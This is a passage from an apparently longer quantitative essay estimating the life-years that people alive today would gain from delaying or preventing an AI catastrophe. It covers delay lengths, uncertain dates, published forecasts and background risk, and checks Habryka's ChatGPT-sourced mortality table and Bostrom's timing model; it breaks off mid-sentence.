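The table uses the survivor curve built earlier from the UN's population figures and world life table, with death rates held at their 2026 level. Gains are in billions of life-years, and the last two columns show the gain from each delay as a share of the gain from prevention.

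| Default date | Ten-year delay | Twenty-year delay | Prevention | Ten-year delay as share of prevention | Twenty-year delay as share of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80 | 152 | 372 | 21% | 41% |
| In 10 years | 72 | 135 | 292 | 25% | 46% |
| In 20 years | 63 | 116 | 220 | 29% | 53% |
| In 30 years | 53 | 95 | 157 | 34% | 60% |
| In 50 years | 30 | 50 | 63 | 48% | 79% |

A ten-year delay would move a catastrophe due in ten years from 2036 to 2046. If all 8.30 billion people alive today gained the full ten years, the total would be 83 billion life-years. But about 680 million die before 2036 and gain nothing, which subtracts 6.8 billion. Another 840 million die between 2036 and 2046 and miss about half of the decade on average, which subtracts a further 4.2 billion and leaves 72 billion.

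The area rule gives the same answer. With 7.62 billion people still alive in 2036 and 6.78 billion in 2046, the area is about 10 × (7.62 + 6.78) / 2, or 72 billion life-years.

Delaying the same catastrophe by 20 years gains 135 billion life-years, 72 billion from the first decade of delay and 63 billion from the second.

The default date can matter as much as the length of the halt. A 20-year halt gains 50 billion life-years if the catastrophe would otherwise come in 50 years. That is slightly less than a ten-year halt gains if the catastrophe would otherwise come in 30 years.

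A long ban could gain people alive today almost as many years of life as prevention would, even if it ended well before the last of them had died. If the catastrophe is otherwise due in ten years, a ban that lasted 32 years, as the missile treaty did, would gain about 197 billion life-years, or two-thirds of what prevention would. A 50-year ban would gain about 260 billion, or 89 per cent. For people alive today, an open-ended treaty that lasted 70 years would therefore be nearly as good as a permanent one, but 50 years would be much better than 20.

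### Why the gain falls while the share rises

If the catastrophe would otherwise happen now, a ten-year delay gains people alive today 80 billion life-years, or 21 per cent of what preventing it altogether would gain them. If it would otherwise happen in 50 years, the same delay gains them 30 billion life-years, or 48 per cent. The gain falls and the share rises because the people alive today will be older and fewer by then, and people born later aren't counted.

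| Default date | Present people still alive (billions) | Average years they have left | Average gain to each from a ten-year delay | Share of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.30 | 44.8 | 9.6 | 21% |
| In 10 years | 7.62 | 38.3 | 9.5 | 25% |
| In 20 years | 6.78 | 32.4 | 9.3 | 29% |
| In 30 years | 5.81 | 27.0 | 9.1 | 34% |
| In 50 years | 3.60 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 48% |

The total gain falls mainly because fewer people are still alive on the default date to benefit. Their number drops by more than half when the date moves from now to 50 years away. Those who remain get most of the ten years in every row, and their average gain falls only from 9.6 years to 8.4.

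The share depends on how much life each survivor has left. The number of survivors doesn't affect it, because having fewer survivors reduces the gain from delay and the gain from prevention in the same proportion. People in the group have 44.8 years left on average today, so 9.6 extra years are about a fifth of that. In 50 years, the survivors will all be at least 50 years old and have 17.5 years left on average, so 8.4 extra years will be almost half.

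The years of life gained from a ten-year delay are the area under the survivor curve in the ten years after the default date. The gain from prevention is the whole area under the curve after that date. If the default date is 50 years away instead of now, the gain from a ten-year delay is 62 per cent smaller, because fewer people alive today will still be living then. The gain from prevention is 83 per cent smaller, because there will be fewer survivors and they will have fewer years left to live on average.

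The share would not rise if people did not age. Suppose that everyone had the same annual death rate, h, at every age. Survivors would then always have 1/h years left on average, however much time had passed. The stake at the default date would be R(T) = S(T)/h, and the share of it that a delay of D years saves would be

[R(T) − R(T + D)] / R(T) = 1 − e^(−hD).

The default date, T, does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so with 1/h set to 44.8 years, a ten-year delay would gain 20 per cent of what prevention would, whether the catastrophe was due now or in 50 years. Bostrom's basic timing model assumes a constant death rate of this kind before superintelligence arrives. The assumption makes little difference for a catastrophe due soon, for which the life table gives 21 per cent, but for one due in 50 years it would give less than half the life table's share.

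Because the share rises with a later default date, people need a shorter delay to gain half the years of life they would gain from prevention. The delay needed is about 25 years if the catastrophe is due now, about 22 if it is due in ten years, and between ten and eleven if it is due in 50 years.

Someone deciding whether to spend effort on a near danger or a distant one should compare gains, and delaying the nearer catastrophe is worth more to people alive today. The share matters when choosing between delaying and preventing a particular catastrophe. It can be high for a distant catastrophe even though the delay is worth less, because present people have less to lose by then and prevention has less to add.

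### Trading delay against probability

The share can also be used to convert a delay into an equivalent reduction in risk. Suppose a catastrophe is certain to happen in ten years, and governments can either postpone it by ten years or make it less likely. If they make it less likely and it does not happen on the default date, it never happens.

Preventing an AI catastrophe for certain would give people alive today 292 billion more life-years, so lowering its probability by one percentage point gives them 2.92 billion on average. The ten-year delay gives them 72 billion, about 25 times as much, so it is worth about as much to them as lowering the probability from 100 to 75 per cent.

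The other shares convert in the same way. Delaying the same catastrophe by 20 years, the minimum that ControlAI seeks, is worth a 46-point cut in its probability. A ten-year delay is worth 21 points if the catastrophe is due now and 48 points if it is due in 50 years. These figures assume that the catastrophe is otherwise certain. If it is less likely, a delay is worth proportionately less.

The delay and the 25-point cut have the same average gain but very different outcomes. With the delay, everyone who lives past 2036 gets some extra time, and everyone still alive in 2046 dies then. With the cut, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody gains anything and a one-in-four chance that everyone lives out their life. Someone who prefers a sure gain to a gamble with the same average would choose the delay. Someone who also cares about people not yet born would lean towards the cut, because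 only prevention lets later generations exist.

A halt could both delay a catastrophe and make it less likely, as its supporters want. Suppose that a ten-year halt moves the catastrophe from 2036 to 2046, and that safety research during the halt lowers its probability. People alive today would have 220 billion life-years at stake in 2046, so each percentage point of reduced risk would gain them 2.2 billion. The research would have to lower the probability by 33 percentage points to gain them as many life-years as the ten-year delay.

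A 20-year halt gains people alive today 135 billion life-years through the added time alone, and only 157 billion are still at stake in 2056. Research during the halt would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 86 percentage points to add as much. If it halved the risk, it would add about 79 billion. So even a halt that produced fairly successful research would benefit people alive today mostly through the added time. This calculation leaves out any medical advances that the halt delayed.

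### Who gains

The averages combine people with very different prospects. The next table shows how many years a ten-year delay and full prevention would each give people who are 10, 40 and 70 today, if the catastrophe would otherwise happen in 10 or 30 years. The gains are averages, calculated from the survival figures in GeoRank's world life table.

| Age now | Due in 10 years: ten-year delay | Due in 10 years: prevention | Due in 30 years: ten-year delay | Due in 30 years: prevention |
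|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 56.8 | 9.5 | 37.3 |
| 40 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| 70 | 4.7 | 5.9 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The default date hardly affects what the 10-year-old gains from a delay, because the child has a 96 per cent chance of being alive in 30 years, at age 40, and few people die in their forties. For the 40-year-old, moving the default date from ten years away to 30 reduces the gain by almost a third, because the chance of reaching 70 is 77 per cent and many who reach it die before 80.

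If the catastrophe is due in ten years, a 70-year-old has a 69 per cent chance of reaching 80 and gains an average of 4.7 years from the delay. If it is due in 30 years, only those who reach 100 gain anything. About 2 per cent of 70-year-olds live that long, so the average gain across all 70-year-olds is about two weeks.

A later default date therefore shifts the benefit towards the young. People now under 20 receive 36 per cent of the life-years gained from a ten-year delay if the catastrophe is due in ten years, 47 per cent if it is due in 30 years and 69 per cent if it is due in 50. People now aged 65 and over receive about 4 per cent if it is due in ten years and almost none if it is due in 30. These shares come from applying the life table to the age groups in Visic's figures.

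How much risk reduction a delay is worth also depends on age. If a catastrophe is due in ten years, a ten-year delay gives the child 17 per cent of the years that prevention would, the 40-year-old 32 per cent and the 70-year-old about 80 per cent. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points instead would give the child 11.4 years on average, compared with 9.8 from the delay. The 40-year-old would gain more from the delay (9.4 years compared with 5.8), as would the 70-year-old (4.7 compared with 1.2).

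People who count only their own remaining years could therefore disagree about which policy is better, even if they agreed on every fact about the danger. The population-wide rate of 25 points shows which policy produces more life-years in total. That policy may not be the better one for a particular person, because the total includes many young people who have many years to lose.

### If death rates keep falling

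Every gain in the table is larger if death rates fall as the UN projects. The same interpolation that raised the total at stake today to just under 400 billion life-years shows how much larger.

If the catastrophe were due in 30 years, about 6.0 billion of the people alive today would still be living on the default date, instead of 5.8 billion. The gains, in billions of life-years, change as follows.

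| Death rates | Ten-year delay | Twenty-year delay | Prevention | Ten-year delay as share of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 2026 level | 53 | 95 | 157 | 34% |
| Falling as the UN projects | 55 | 100 | 180 | 31% |

The gain from a ten-year delay rises by only about 5 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent for prevention, because most of the extra life comes after the delay ends in 2066. The delay's gain is therefore a smaller share of the gain from prevention.

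An earlier default date makes the gain from delay even more certain. If the catastrophe is due in ten years, a ten-year delay gains 72 billion life-years, and falling death rates add less than 1 billion to that. They add about 25 billion to the gain from prevention, so the exchange rate drops from 25 points to 23.

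## When the date and the danger are uncertain

Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would come, or whether one would come at all. Let p be the probability that it comes if nobody acts, and let the default date T take several possible values, some likelier than others. The expected gain, which averages over all the possibilities according to how likely each one is, is then

expected gain = p × average over T of [R(T) − R(T + D)].

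The part in brackets is the gain for a known date. Multiplying by p allows for the chance that no catastrophe was coming.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no catastrophe comes, a 25 per cent chance of one in ten years and a 25 per cent chance of one in 30 years. A ten-year delay gains 72 billion life-years if the catastrophe was due in ten years and 53 billion if it was due in 30. The expected gain is 0.25 × 72 plus 0.25 × 53, or about 31 billion life-years.

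### A spread of dates

Uncertainty about the date alone makes little difference. If a catastrophe is certain and equally likely to come in 10 or 30 years, a ten-year delay gains 62.5 billion life-years on average, compared with 63 billion if it is certain to come in 20 years.

The two figures are close because the gain falls at a nearly steady rate as the default date moves later. It drops by about 8 billion life-years over the first decade, 9 billion over the second and 10 billion over the third. The increase in the gain if the date is earlier than expected therefore almost offsets the decrease if it is later. If a catastrophe is equally likely to come now or in 40 years, the gain is still 61 billion life-years.

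The approximation fails when some possible dates lie beyond the lifetimes of people alive today, because the gain cannot fall below zero. With even odds of a catastrophe now or in 100 years, a ten-year delay gains 40 billion life-years, compared with 30 billion if the catastrophe is certain to happen in 50 years.

### Forecasts as inputs

Most published forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

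Others expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert surveyed by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in spring 2026 gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050.

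These dates are for the capability, and a catastrophe might come years later or never. In a debate with Erdil on Patel's podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures update, said he expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, but he denied that everyone will probably be dead by then.

The largest recent source for p is a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 per cent,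 but warns that their answers probably reflect published surveys and other human writing.

The next table combines these dates and probabilities to give the expected gain from a ten-year delay, in billions of life-years. For illustration only, the catastrophe is assumed to come as soon as the capability does.

| Illustrative default date | p = 5% (median researcher) | p = 16.2% (mean) | p = 70% (top of the middle 90%) |
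|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (AI Futures Project) | 3.9 | 12.7 | 55 |
| 2040 (Erdil) | 3.4 | 11.1 | 48 |
| 2050 (LEAP's median expert) | 3.0 | 9.6 | 41 |

Moving the date from the end of 2027 to 2050 lowers the gain by a quarter, while using researchers' mean probability instead of their median more than triples it. Disagreement about whether a catastrophe will come therefore affects the gain much more than disagreement about when. If the catastrophe came later than the capability, each extra year would lower the gain by only 1 or 2 per cent.

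Someone who trusted all the researchers equally would use the mean, because the expected gain is proportional to p. But the survey question does not closely match p, because disempowerment could leave people alive and the question set no deadline. Some respondents may therefore have had in mind a catastrophe too distant to affect anyone alive today. Estimates also depend on who is asked. People attending an event at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent on a similar question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend.

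For dates too, the average is a better choice than the median. LEAP's experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, which makes the average date later than the median. If we place each quarter of the probability at the middle of its interval and end the last interval in 2100, the average date is about 2055. A ten-year delay of a catastrophe that is certain to happen gains about 53 billion life-years when calculated over the whole spread of dates, compared with 55 billion using only the average date and 59 billion using only the median.

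A forecast used for T should also describe a world where nobody slows AI down, because T is the default date. Lifland and colleagues say their forecast does. Other forecasts may already include delays from regulation, and using those dates to value a halt would partly count the same delay twice.

### Forecasts of the catastrophe itself

A few forecasts attach a date to the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, writes that Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade. He adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

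If a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over the next decade, its average date is five years away and a ten-year delay has an expected gain of about 7.6 billion life-years. With Williams's figure, the gain is about 55 billion. Both risk estimates are personal judgements, and the calculations leave out any danger after the periods they cover.

LEAP's experts are less worried. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts this at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. At these probabilities, a ten-year delay would be worth about 5 billion life-years if the catastrophe killed everyone, and about half a billion if it killed a random tenth of the population.

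With slow progress, the experts' figure for 2100 falls from 10 to 2 per cent. The date and the probability of a catastrophe are therefore linked, and multiplying an average probability by an average over all dates can give the wrong answer. Suppose rapid and slow progress are equally likely, and a catastrophe would come in ten years with rapid progress, for a gain of 72 billion life-years, or in 30 years with slow progress, for a gain of 53 billion. Multiplying the overall probability of 6 per cent by the simple average of the two gains, 62.5 billion, gives 3.7 billion life-years. Calculating each case separately gives 0.5 × 10% × 72 billion plus 0.5 × 2% × 53 billion, or 4.1 billion. The second answer is right because five-sixths of the probability of catastrophe comes from the case with rapid progress. The formula must therefore average over the dates on which a catastrophe would come,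 given that one happens.

When the date of a catastrophe is uncertain, delaying the start of a halt can also lose life-years. If there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within the next year, a ten-year halt that begins a year from now has a 10 per cent chance of coming too late. It would therefore miss an expected 7.9 billion life-years that an immediate halt would gain.

### When a delay also lowers the danger

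Suppose that safety research during a delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to p′. Without the delay, people alive today expect to lose p × R(T) life-years. With it, they expect to lose p′ × R(T + D). The difference splits into two parts:

gain = p × [R(T) − R(T + D)] + (p − p′) × R(T + D).

The first part of the gain is the time added by the delay, calculated at the original level of danger. The second comes from the lower chance of losing the years of life that remain after the new date.

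If a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening in ten years, and a ten-year delay lowers the probability to 40 per cent, people alive today gain an expected 58 billion life-years. The extra time accounts for 36 billion of these (0.5 × 72 billion), and the lower risk for the other 22 billion (0.1 × 220 billion).

The size of each part depends on which we count first, but the total does not. If we count the lower risk first, from the old date onwards, it is worth 0.1 × 292 billion, or about 29 billion life-years. The time bought is then worth 0.4 × 72 billion, also about 29 billion. About 7 billion life-years come from the delay and the research together, so they can go in either part. The formula above includes them in the time bought.

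On that accounting, the lower risk is worth more than the time when

(p − p′) / p > [R(T) − R(T + D)] / R(T + D).

The left-hand side is the fraction of the danger that the research removes, so the threshold is the same whether p starts at 5 or 50 per cent.

| Default date | One-year delay | Ten-year delay | Twenty-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.3% | 27% | 69% |
| In 10 years | 2.7% | 33% | 86% |
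| In 30 years | 3.8% | 51% | over 100% |

Each figure is the fraction of the danger that research must remove to gain as many life-years as the delay itself. If a catastrophe due in 30 years is delayed by 20 years, even removing all the danger would gain fewer life-years than the delay, because most of the life-years still at stake fall within those 20 years.

Short pauses are different because even modest success in the safety research that Amodei hopes for would gain more life-years than the delay itself. At the survey's mean probability of 16.2 per cent, postponing an immediate catastrophe by a year gains 1.3 billion life-years, even if the year's research achieves nothing. If the research lowers the probability by one percentage point, that adds 3.6 billion.

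### When a delay raises the danger

The same formula covers a delay that makes a catastrophe more likely. In that case p′ is higher than p, and the second part becomes a loss.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, describes one way this could happen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). If companies built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the systems, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen. Less careful developers might then use them. Christiano proposes that companies pause earlier and stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their models and research. The objection applies mainly to delays that begin after the dangerous system exists.

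The table's percentages also show how much extra danger would cancel the value of the added time. For a catastrophe due in ten years, a ten-year delay still benefits people alive today unless it raises the probability of catastrophe by more than a third, for example from 50 to more than 66 per cent.

Postponing an immediate catastrophe by a year does more harm than good if the delay raises its probability from 10 per cent to more than about 10.2 per cent. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so the value of a short pause depends almost entirely on whether it makes the eventual technology safer or more dangerous. A long halt, by contrast, can be worthwhile even if it increases the danger somewhat, because it gives people so much extra time.

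### Other dangers in the meantime

Postponing an AI catastrophe does not protect people from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or other threats. If one of these caused human extinction during the delay, the rest of the delay would add no years of life.

The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that such background risks can greatly reduce estimates of what preventing extinction is worth. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in a single period, such as a century, from the cumulative risk over many periods. If the risk in each period is r, the cumulative risk over N periods is

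1 − (1 − r)^N.

A 20 per cent risk per century therefore becomes an 89 per cent risk over a thousand years. This undermines estimates that assume humanity will survive for a very long time once it escapes one danger. Thorstad's example is a calculation of the benefits of biosecurity that assumes a population of ten billion for a million years, or 10,000 centuries. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses a simple model to calculate that, with a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity's expected future is only four centuries.

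The correction is much smaller for people alive today, because nearly all of them will have died within a century anyway. We make the correction by multiplying each point on the survivor curve by the chance that nothing else has caused extinction by then. The next table shows the corrected gains, in billions of life-years, for a catastrophe otherwise certain to come in ten years.

| Risk of extinction from other causes | Equivalent annual risk | Ten-year delay | Prevention |
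|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72 | 292 |
| 1% per century | 0.01% | 72 | 291 |
| 20% per century | 0.22% | 70 | 270 |

Thorstad uses the 1 and 20 per cent rates as an optimistic and a pessimistic case. Even the pessimistic rate lowers the gain from the delay by only about 3 per cent, because the years the delay adds are on average 15 years away and the cumulative risk by then is 3.3 per cent. It lowers the gain from prevention by 7 per cent, because the years prevention adds are on average 35 years away. The pessimistic rate is also too high for this purpose, since it reflects estimates of existential risk from all causes, including AI.

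Background risk matters more if safe AI would end it. That possibility is a version of what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will later fall to a low level. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis, but if it is true, a halt prolongs the dangerous period in every case where AI would have been safe.

Suppose that AI arrives in ten years and either kills everyone or ends all other extinction risks, and that a halt postpones either outcome by ten years. If the AI would have been safe, the halt exposes people alive today to the other risks for longer, and at the pessimistic background rate they lose about 5.5 billion life-years. If the AI would have killed everyone, they gain 70 billion. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected loss is about 3 billion life-years and the expected gain is 35 billion.

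If p is low enough, the loss is greater than the gain. At the pessimistic rate, this happens when p is below about 7 per cent, which is above the median researcher's estimate of 5 per cent. At the optimistic rate, it happens only when p is below about 0.4 per cent.

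## Oliver Habryka's one-percent-a-year argument and its mortality table

If safe AI would greatly lengthen people's lives, anyone who dies while it is delayed misses that benefit. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, discussed this loss in a 2025 exchange there. He argued that the case for slowing AI becomes much weaker if only people alive today count. He said people with this view want to slow down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1 per cent.

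Habryka considers it unreasonable to disregard future people. Even if only people alive today mattered, he thinks rushing to build AGI as companies do now would be a mistake.

The exchange took place in the comments on Soares's *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which urges people to state their fears about AI openly. One commenter compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, saying that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. Another objected that extinction would be much worse than 8 billion deaths because the future could contain far more people. A third asked why this mattered, since 8 billion deaths already seemed to outweigh any lives AI could save through medical progress.

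Habryka replied that the answer is far less obvious if future people are left out. Someone who cared only about the current generation would want above all to make it immortal, and building AGI is probably the best way to try. If AGI took 50 years or more to build, most people alive today would have died of ageing by then. Rushing would probably have been better for them if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction.

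Matthew Barnett is among those who give substantial weight to the interests of the living. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, he finds the case for faster AI fairly strong when he considers people who already exist, and he regards acceleration as acceptable if it comes with adequate safety measures. He thinks the long-term arguments for delay are weak and uncertain.

### Checking the mortality table

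Habryka supported his argument with a table, which he attributed to ChatGPT, of how many people alive in 2025 would be dead after each decade. Its figure for the first decade is right, but the later ones are much too high. The next table compares these figures with the survivor curve calculated earlier, first with death rates held at their 2026 level and then with death rates falling as the UN projects.

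| Years from now | Dead, in Habryka's table | Dead, at 2026 death rates | Dead, if death rates fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 20 | 25% | 18% | 17% |
| 30 | 49% | 30% | 28% |
| 40 | 74% | 43% | 40% |
| 50 | 86% | 57% | 52% |

The world's age structure alone shows that the later figures in Habryka's table are wrong. Half of all people are under 31, so for 49 per cent to die within 30 years, the number of deaths would have to nearly equal the number of people now over 31. Almost a quarter of people are under 15, and most of them will still be alive in 50 years, in their fifties and early sixties. Those survivors alone would equal about a fifth of today's population, but the table has only 14 per cent of people still alive by then.

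The UN's projections confirm that Habryka's table overstates deaths. The UN expects 6.42 billion people to be 25 or over in mid-2050. These are the survivors of the 8.23 billion alive in 2025 (StatisticsTimes, *World population*, 2026), so about 1.8 billion, or 22 per cent, will have died. The table gives 25 per cent for 2045 and 49 per cent for 2055, which implies about 37 per cent for 2050.

The median age provides a second check. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2019, Volume II* (2019) projects that it will rise from 36.2 years in 2050 to 39.2 in 2075, so it should be about 38 in 2063. Half of the roughly 10.2 billion people expected by then will therefore have been alive in 2025. With 5.1 billion survivors, about 38 per cent of the 2025 population will have died, while Habryka's table implies nearly 70 per cent. The projection is older, but its median age of 41.9 for 2100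 is close to the 42 that the Pew Research Center reports.

In Habryka's table, 7.1 billion people have died by 2075 and about 1.1 billion are still alive. The UN expects twice that many people aged 65 and over in the late 2070s, all of whom were already alive in 2025.

Because of the error, Habryka's table shows half of the people alive today dying within just over 30 years. On the survivor curve, this takes about 45 years, or about 48 if death rates fall as projected.

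### How much risk a year of waiting must remove

The 1 per cent rule depends on how fast people alive today die. Suppose safe AI would extend the life of everyone alive at its arrival so much that ordinary lifespans hardly matter. The aim is then for as many of today's people as possible to reach that point safely.

If AI arrives now and kills everyone with probability p, the expected number who benefit is (1 − p) × S(0). If it arrives after a wait of W years, and the wait has changed the probability to p′, the expected number is (1 − p′) × S(W). Waiting is better when

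p − p′ > (1 − p) × [S(0)/S(W) − 1].

For a one-year wait, the part in square brackets is almost exactly the annual death rate, which is about 0.7 per cent for people alive today. If the initial danger is small, a one-year wait must therefore lower it by about 0.7 percentage points.

| Period | Annual death rate of present people | Rate implied by Habryka's table |
|---|---|---|
| First decade | 0.9% | 0.8% |
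| Second decade | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Third decade | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Fourth decade | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Fifth decade | 2.7% | 6.0% |

One per cent a year is a reasonable round number for the death rate in the first decade. The real rate passes 1 per cent after about ten years and keeps rising as the group ages. In Habryka's table, the rate rises far too quickly and then falls in the fifth decade, although the survivors are ten years older by then. Someone who relied on the table would require each year of waiting in the third decade to bring more than twice as much safety progress as the real death rate justifies.

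But the rule is too strict when the risk is high, because people who die during the wait lose only a chance of a longer life, and that chance is small if AI would probably have killed them anyway. The next table shows how many percentage points the risk would have to fall to justify each wait. "Never" means that even eliminating the risk would not justify the wait.

| Risk if AI arrives now | One-year wait | Ten-year wait | Thirty-year wait | Fifty-year wait |
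|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 8.0 | never | never |
| 50% | 0.4 | 4.5 | 21 | never |
| 80% | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.6 | 26 |

If the risk is 50 per cent, for example, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to below about 45.5 per cent. Habryka thinks the risk from deploying superintelligence is much higher than 50 per cent. With an estimate that high, even someone who counted only people alive today could favour waiting for decades.

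These figures leave out the extra years that people live before a catastrophe. Suppose that with safe AI, everyone who survives until it arrives would live another 1,000 years from today. If the AI is safe, a year's wait would then shorten lives by an average of about seven years, because 0.7 per cent of people would die before it arrived. If the AI is deadly, the wait gives each person about one more year. The extra year outweighs the loss only if the chance that the AI is deadly is above about 88 per cent. Below that, the wait is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer.

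If AI lengthened lives by much less, the extra year would matter more. Bostrom analyzes this trade-off more fully in his timing models, which also account for gradual progress in safety research.

### One gamble against a long wait

The comparison is simplest if waiting would make AI completely safe. Launching now would then give people alive today a 1 − p chance of a much longer life, where p is the risk of extinction, while waiting would guarantee it to those who survive the wait. Launching now is better for them if p is lower than the share who would die waiting. The percentages in the mortality table are therefore the highest risks worth taking to avoid each wait.

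To avoid a 30-year wait, for example, it would be worth accepting a risk of up to 49 per cent under Habryka's figures, but only up to 30 per cent under the survivor curve. For a 40-year wait, the limit is 74 per cent under his figures and 43 per cent under the curve. A 50 per cent risk is worth accepting under the curve only if the alternative is a wait of more than about 45 years, compared with just over 30 under his figures.

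Habryka's original claim about a 50-year wait still holds after the correction. Fifty-seven per cent of people alive today would die during the wait, or 52 per cent if death rates fall, so a gamble with a risk just under 50 per cent would still be slightly better for them than waiting. His table would have supported a much stronger claim, justifying a risk of up to 86 per cent.

He also wrote that someone who counts only present people should accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction to extend their lives by more than about 35 years. This compares the gamble with never building AI. People alive today have 44.8 years left on average, and an immediate gamble would give them a 50 per cent chance of losing them all. To make up for this, success would have to add another 44.8 years, or about 48 if death rates fall. Habryka's table implies an average of only about 31 years left, so it makes the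 gamble look attractive at too small a gain.

The two break-even points, a wait of about 45 years and an extension of about 45 years, agree only by coincidence.

### Would the rule eventually cause extinction?

Habryka objected that following the 1 per cent rule consistently would more likely than not cause human extinction within a century. For a separate 1 per cent risk every year, Thorstad's formula for cumulative risk gives

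1 − 0.99^100 = 63 per cent.

The total passes 50 per cent after 69 years. Using the world's current death rate of 0.77 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent lowers the total for a century to 54 per cent, which is still more than half.

The arithmetic is right, but the rule doesn't require anyone to take a new risk every year. Habryka called 1 per cent a minimum, but it is the most extra risk the rule allows for getting AI a year sooner. Someone following the rule would accept a one-time extra risk of up to roughly ten percentage points to avoid waiting ten years for a safer AI. The rule sets no limit on the risk that would remain after waiting.

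Another commenter similarly objected that people who want as many of the living as possible to survive for more than 1,000 years should not keep taking gambles that will probably kill everyone, unless the goal is very hard to reach without immense risk. The commenter also expected that, apart from AI, people would have few chances to live much longer by accepting a greater danger to humanity's future. Once AI had lengthened their lives, they would have little reason to gamble again.

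The rule supports this reply, because the risk it allows depends on the death rate. If people lived another 1,000 years on average, only about 0.1 per cent would die each year. A year's wait would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If people accepted that much risk every year for a century, the total risk would be about 10 per cent instead of 63.

Habryka's objection is stronger if AI lengthens lives in small steps. If each new generation of AI brought modest medical progress and a new risk of extinction, death rates would stay high enough to justify taking the next risk, and the risks would add up much as he describes. The reply to his objection works only if one success lowers death rates enough to remove most of the reason to hurry.

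### What the rule would mean for policy

The same commenter thought that even people who accepted the 1 per cent rule should support much more caution than the world is likely to show. They estimated a chance of about 7 per cent that the world's spending and delay would come close to what the rule would justify. Heavy investment in safety research would be easy to justify, since much of it need not delay powerful AI.

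This commenter also thought it reasonable to wait about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI. During that time, people could use AI systems at or somewhat below the level of top human experts, under close control. If these systems helped doctors halve death rates throughout the decade, for instance, about 4 per cent of people alive today would die during it instead of 8 per cent, and the cut in risk needed to justify the delay would also be about half as large.

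Another participant proposed pursuing longer lives directly. They estimated that the AI industry spends about $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research receives far less than $10 billion, and argued that moving the money to longevity research would involve almost no risk of extinction. Habryka doubted that this would work as well, because people are not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. If he is wrong, people alive today lose much less by waiting, since medicine could lengthen their lives without superintelligence.

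The commenter who favoured a ten-year delay agreed with Habryka that whom we count still affects policy. Counting only people alive today would rule out the long pauses that MIRI often discusses. The survivor curve supports this if the danger is moderate. At a 50 per cent risk, even making AI completely safe would not justify waiting more than about 45 years. At an 80 per cent risk, however, waiting up to about 68 years could still be worthwhile if it made AI safe.

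## Bostrom's model, in which successful AI also ends ageing

In a February 2026 working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that if superintelligence goes well, it will soon produce medicine that restores old people to youthful health. As in Habryka's argument, anyone who dies during a delay then misses that benefit. Most of the calculations so far assume instead that people who escape a catastrophe live ordinary lifespans.

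Bostrom counts only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation being considered by a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die on the operating table, but will die fairly soon without surgery. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon might help, as long as the patient lives that long. Bostrom rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because people are not safe if they decline to play, since about 170,000 die every day.

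### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it, the rounded estimate discussed earlier, and about 1,400 with it. The 1,400 figure comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. If people faced that rate for ever, they would live another 1/0.0007 years on average.

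Suppose that launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

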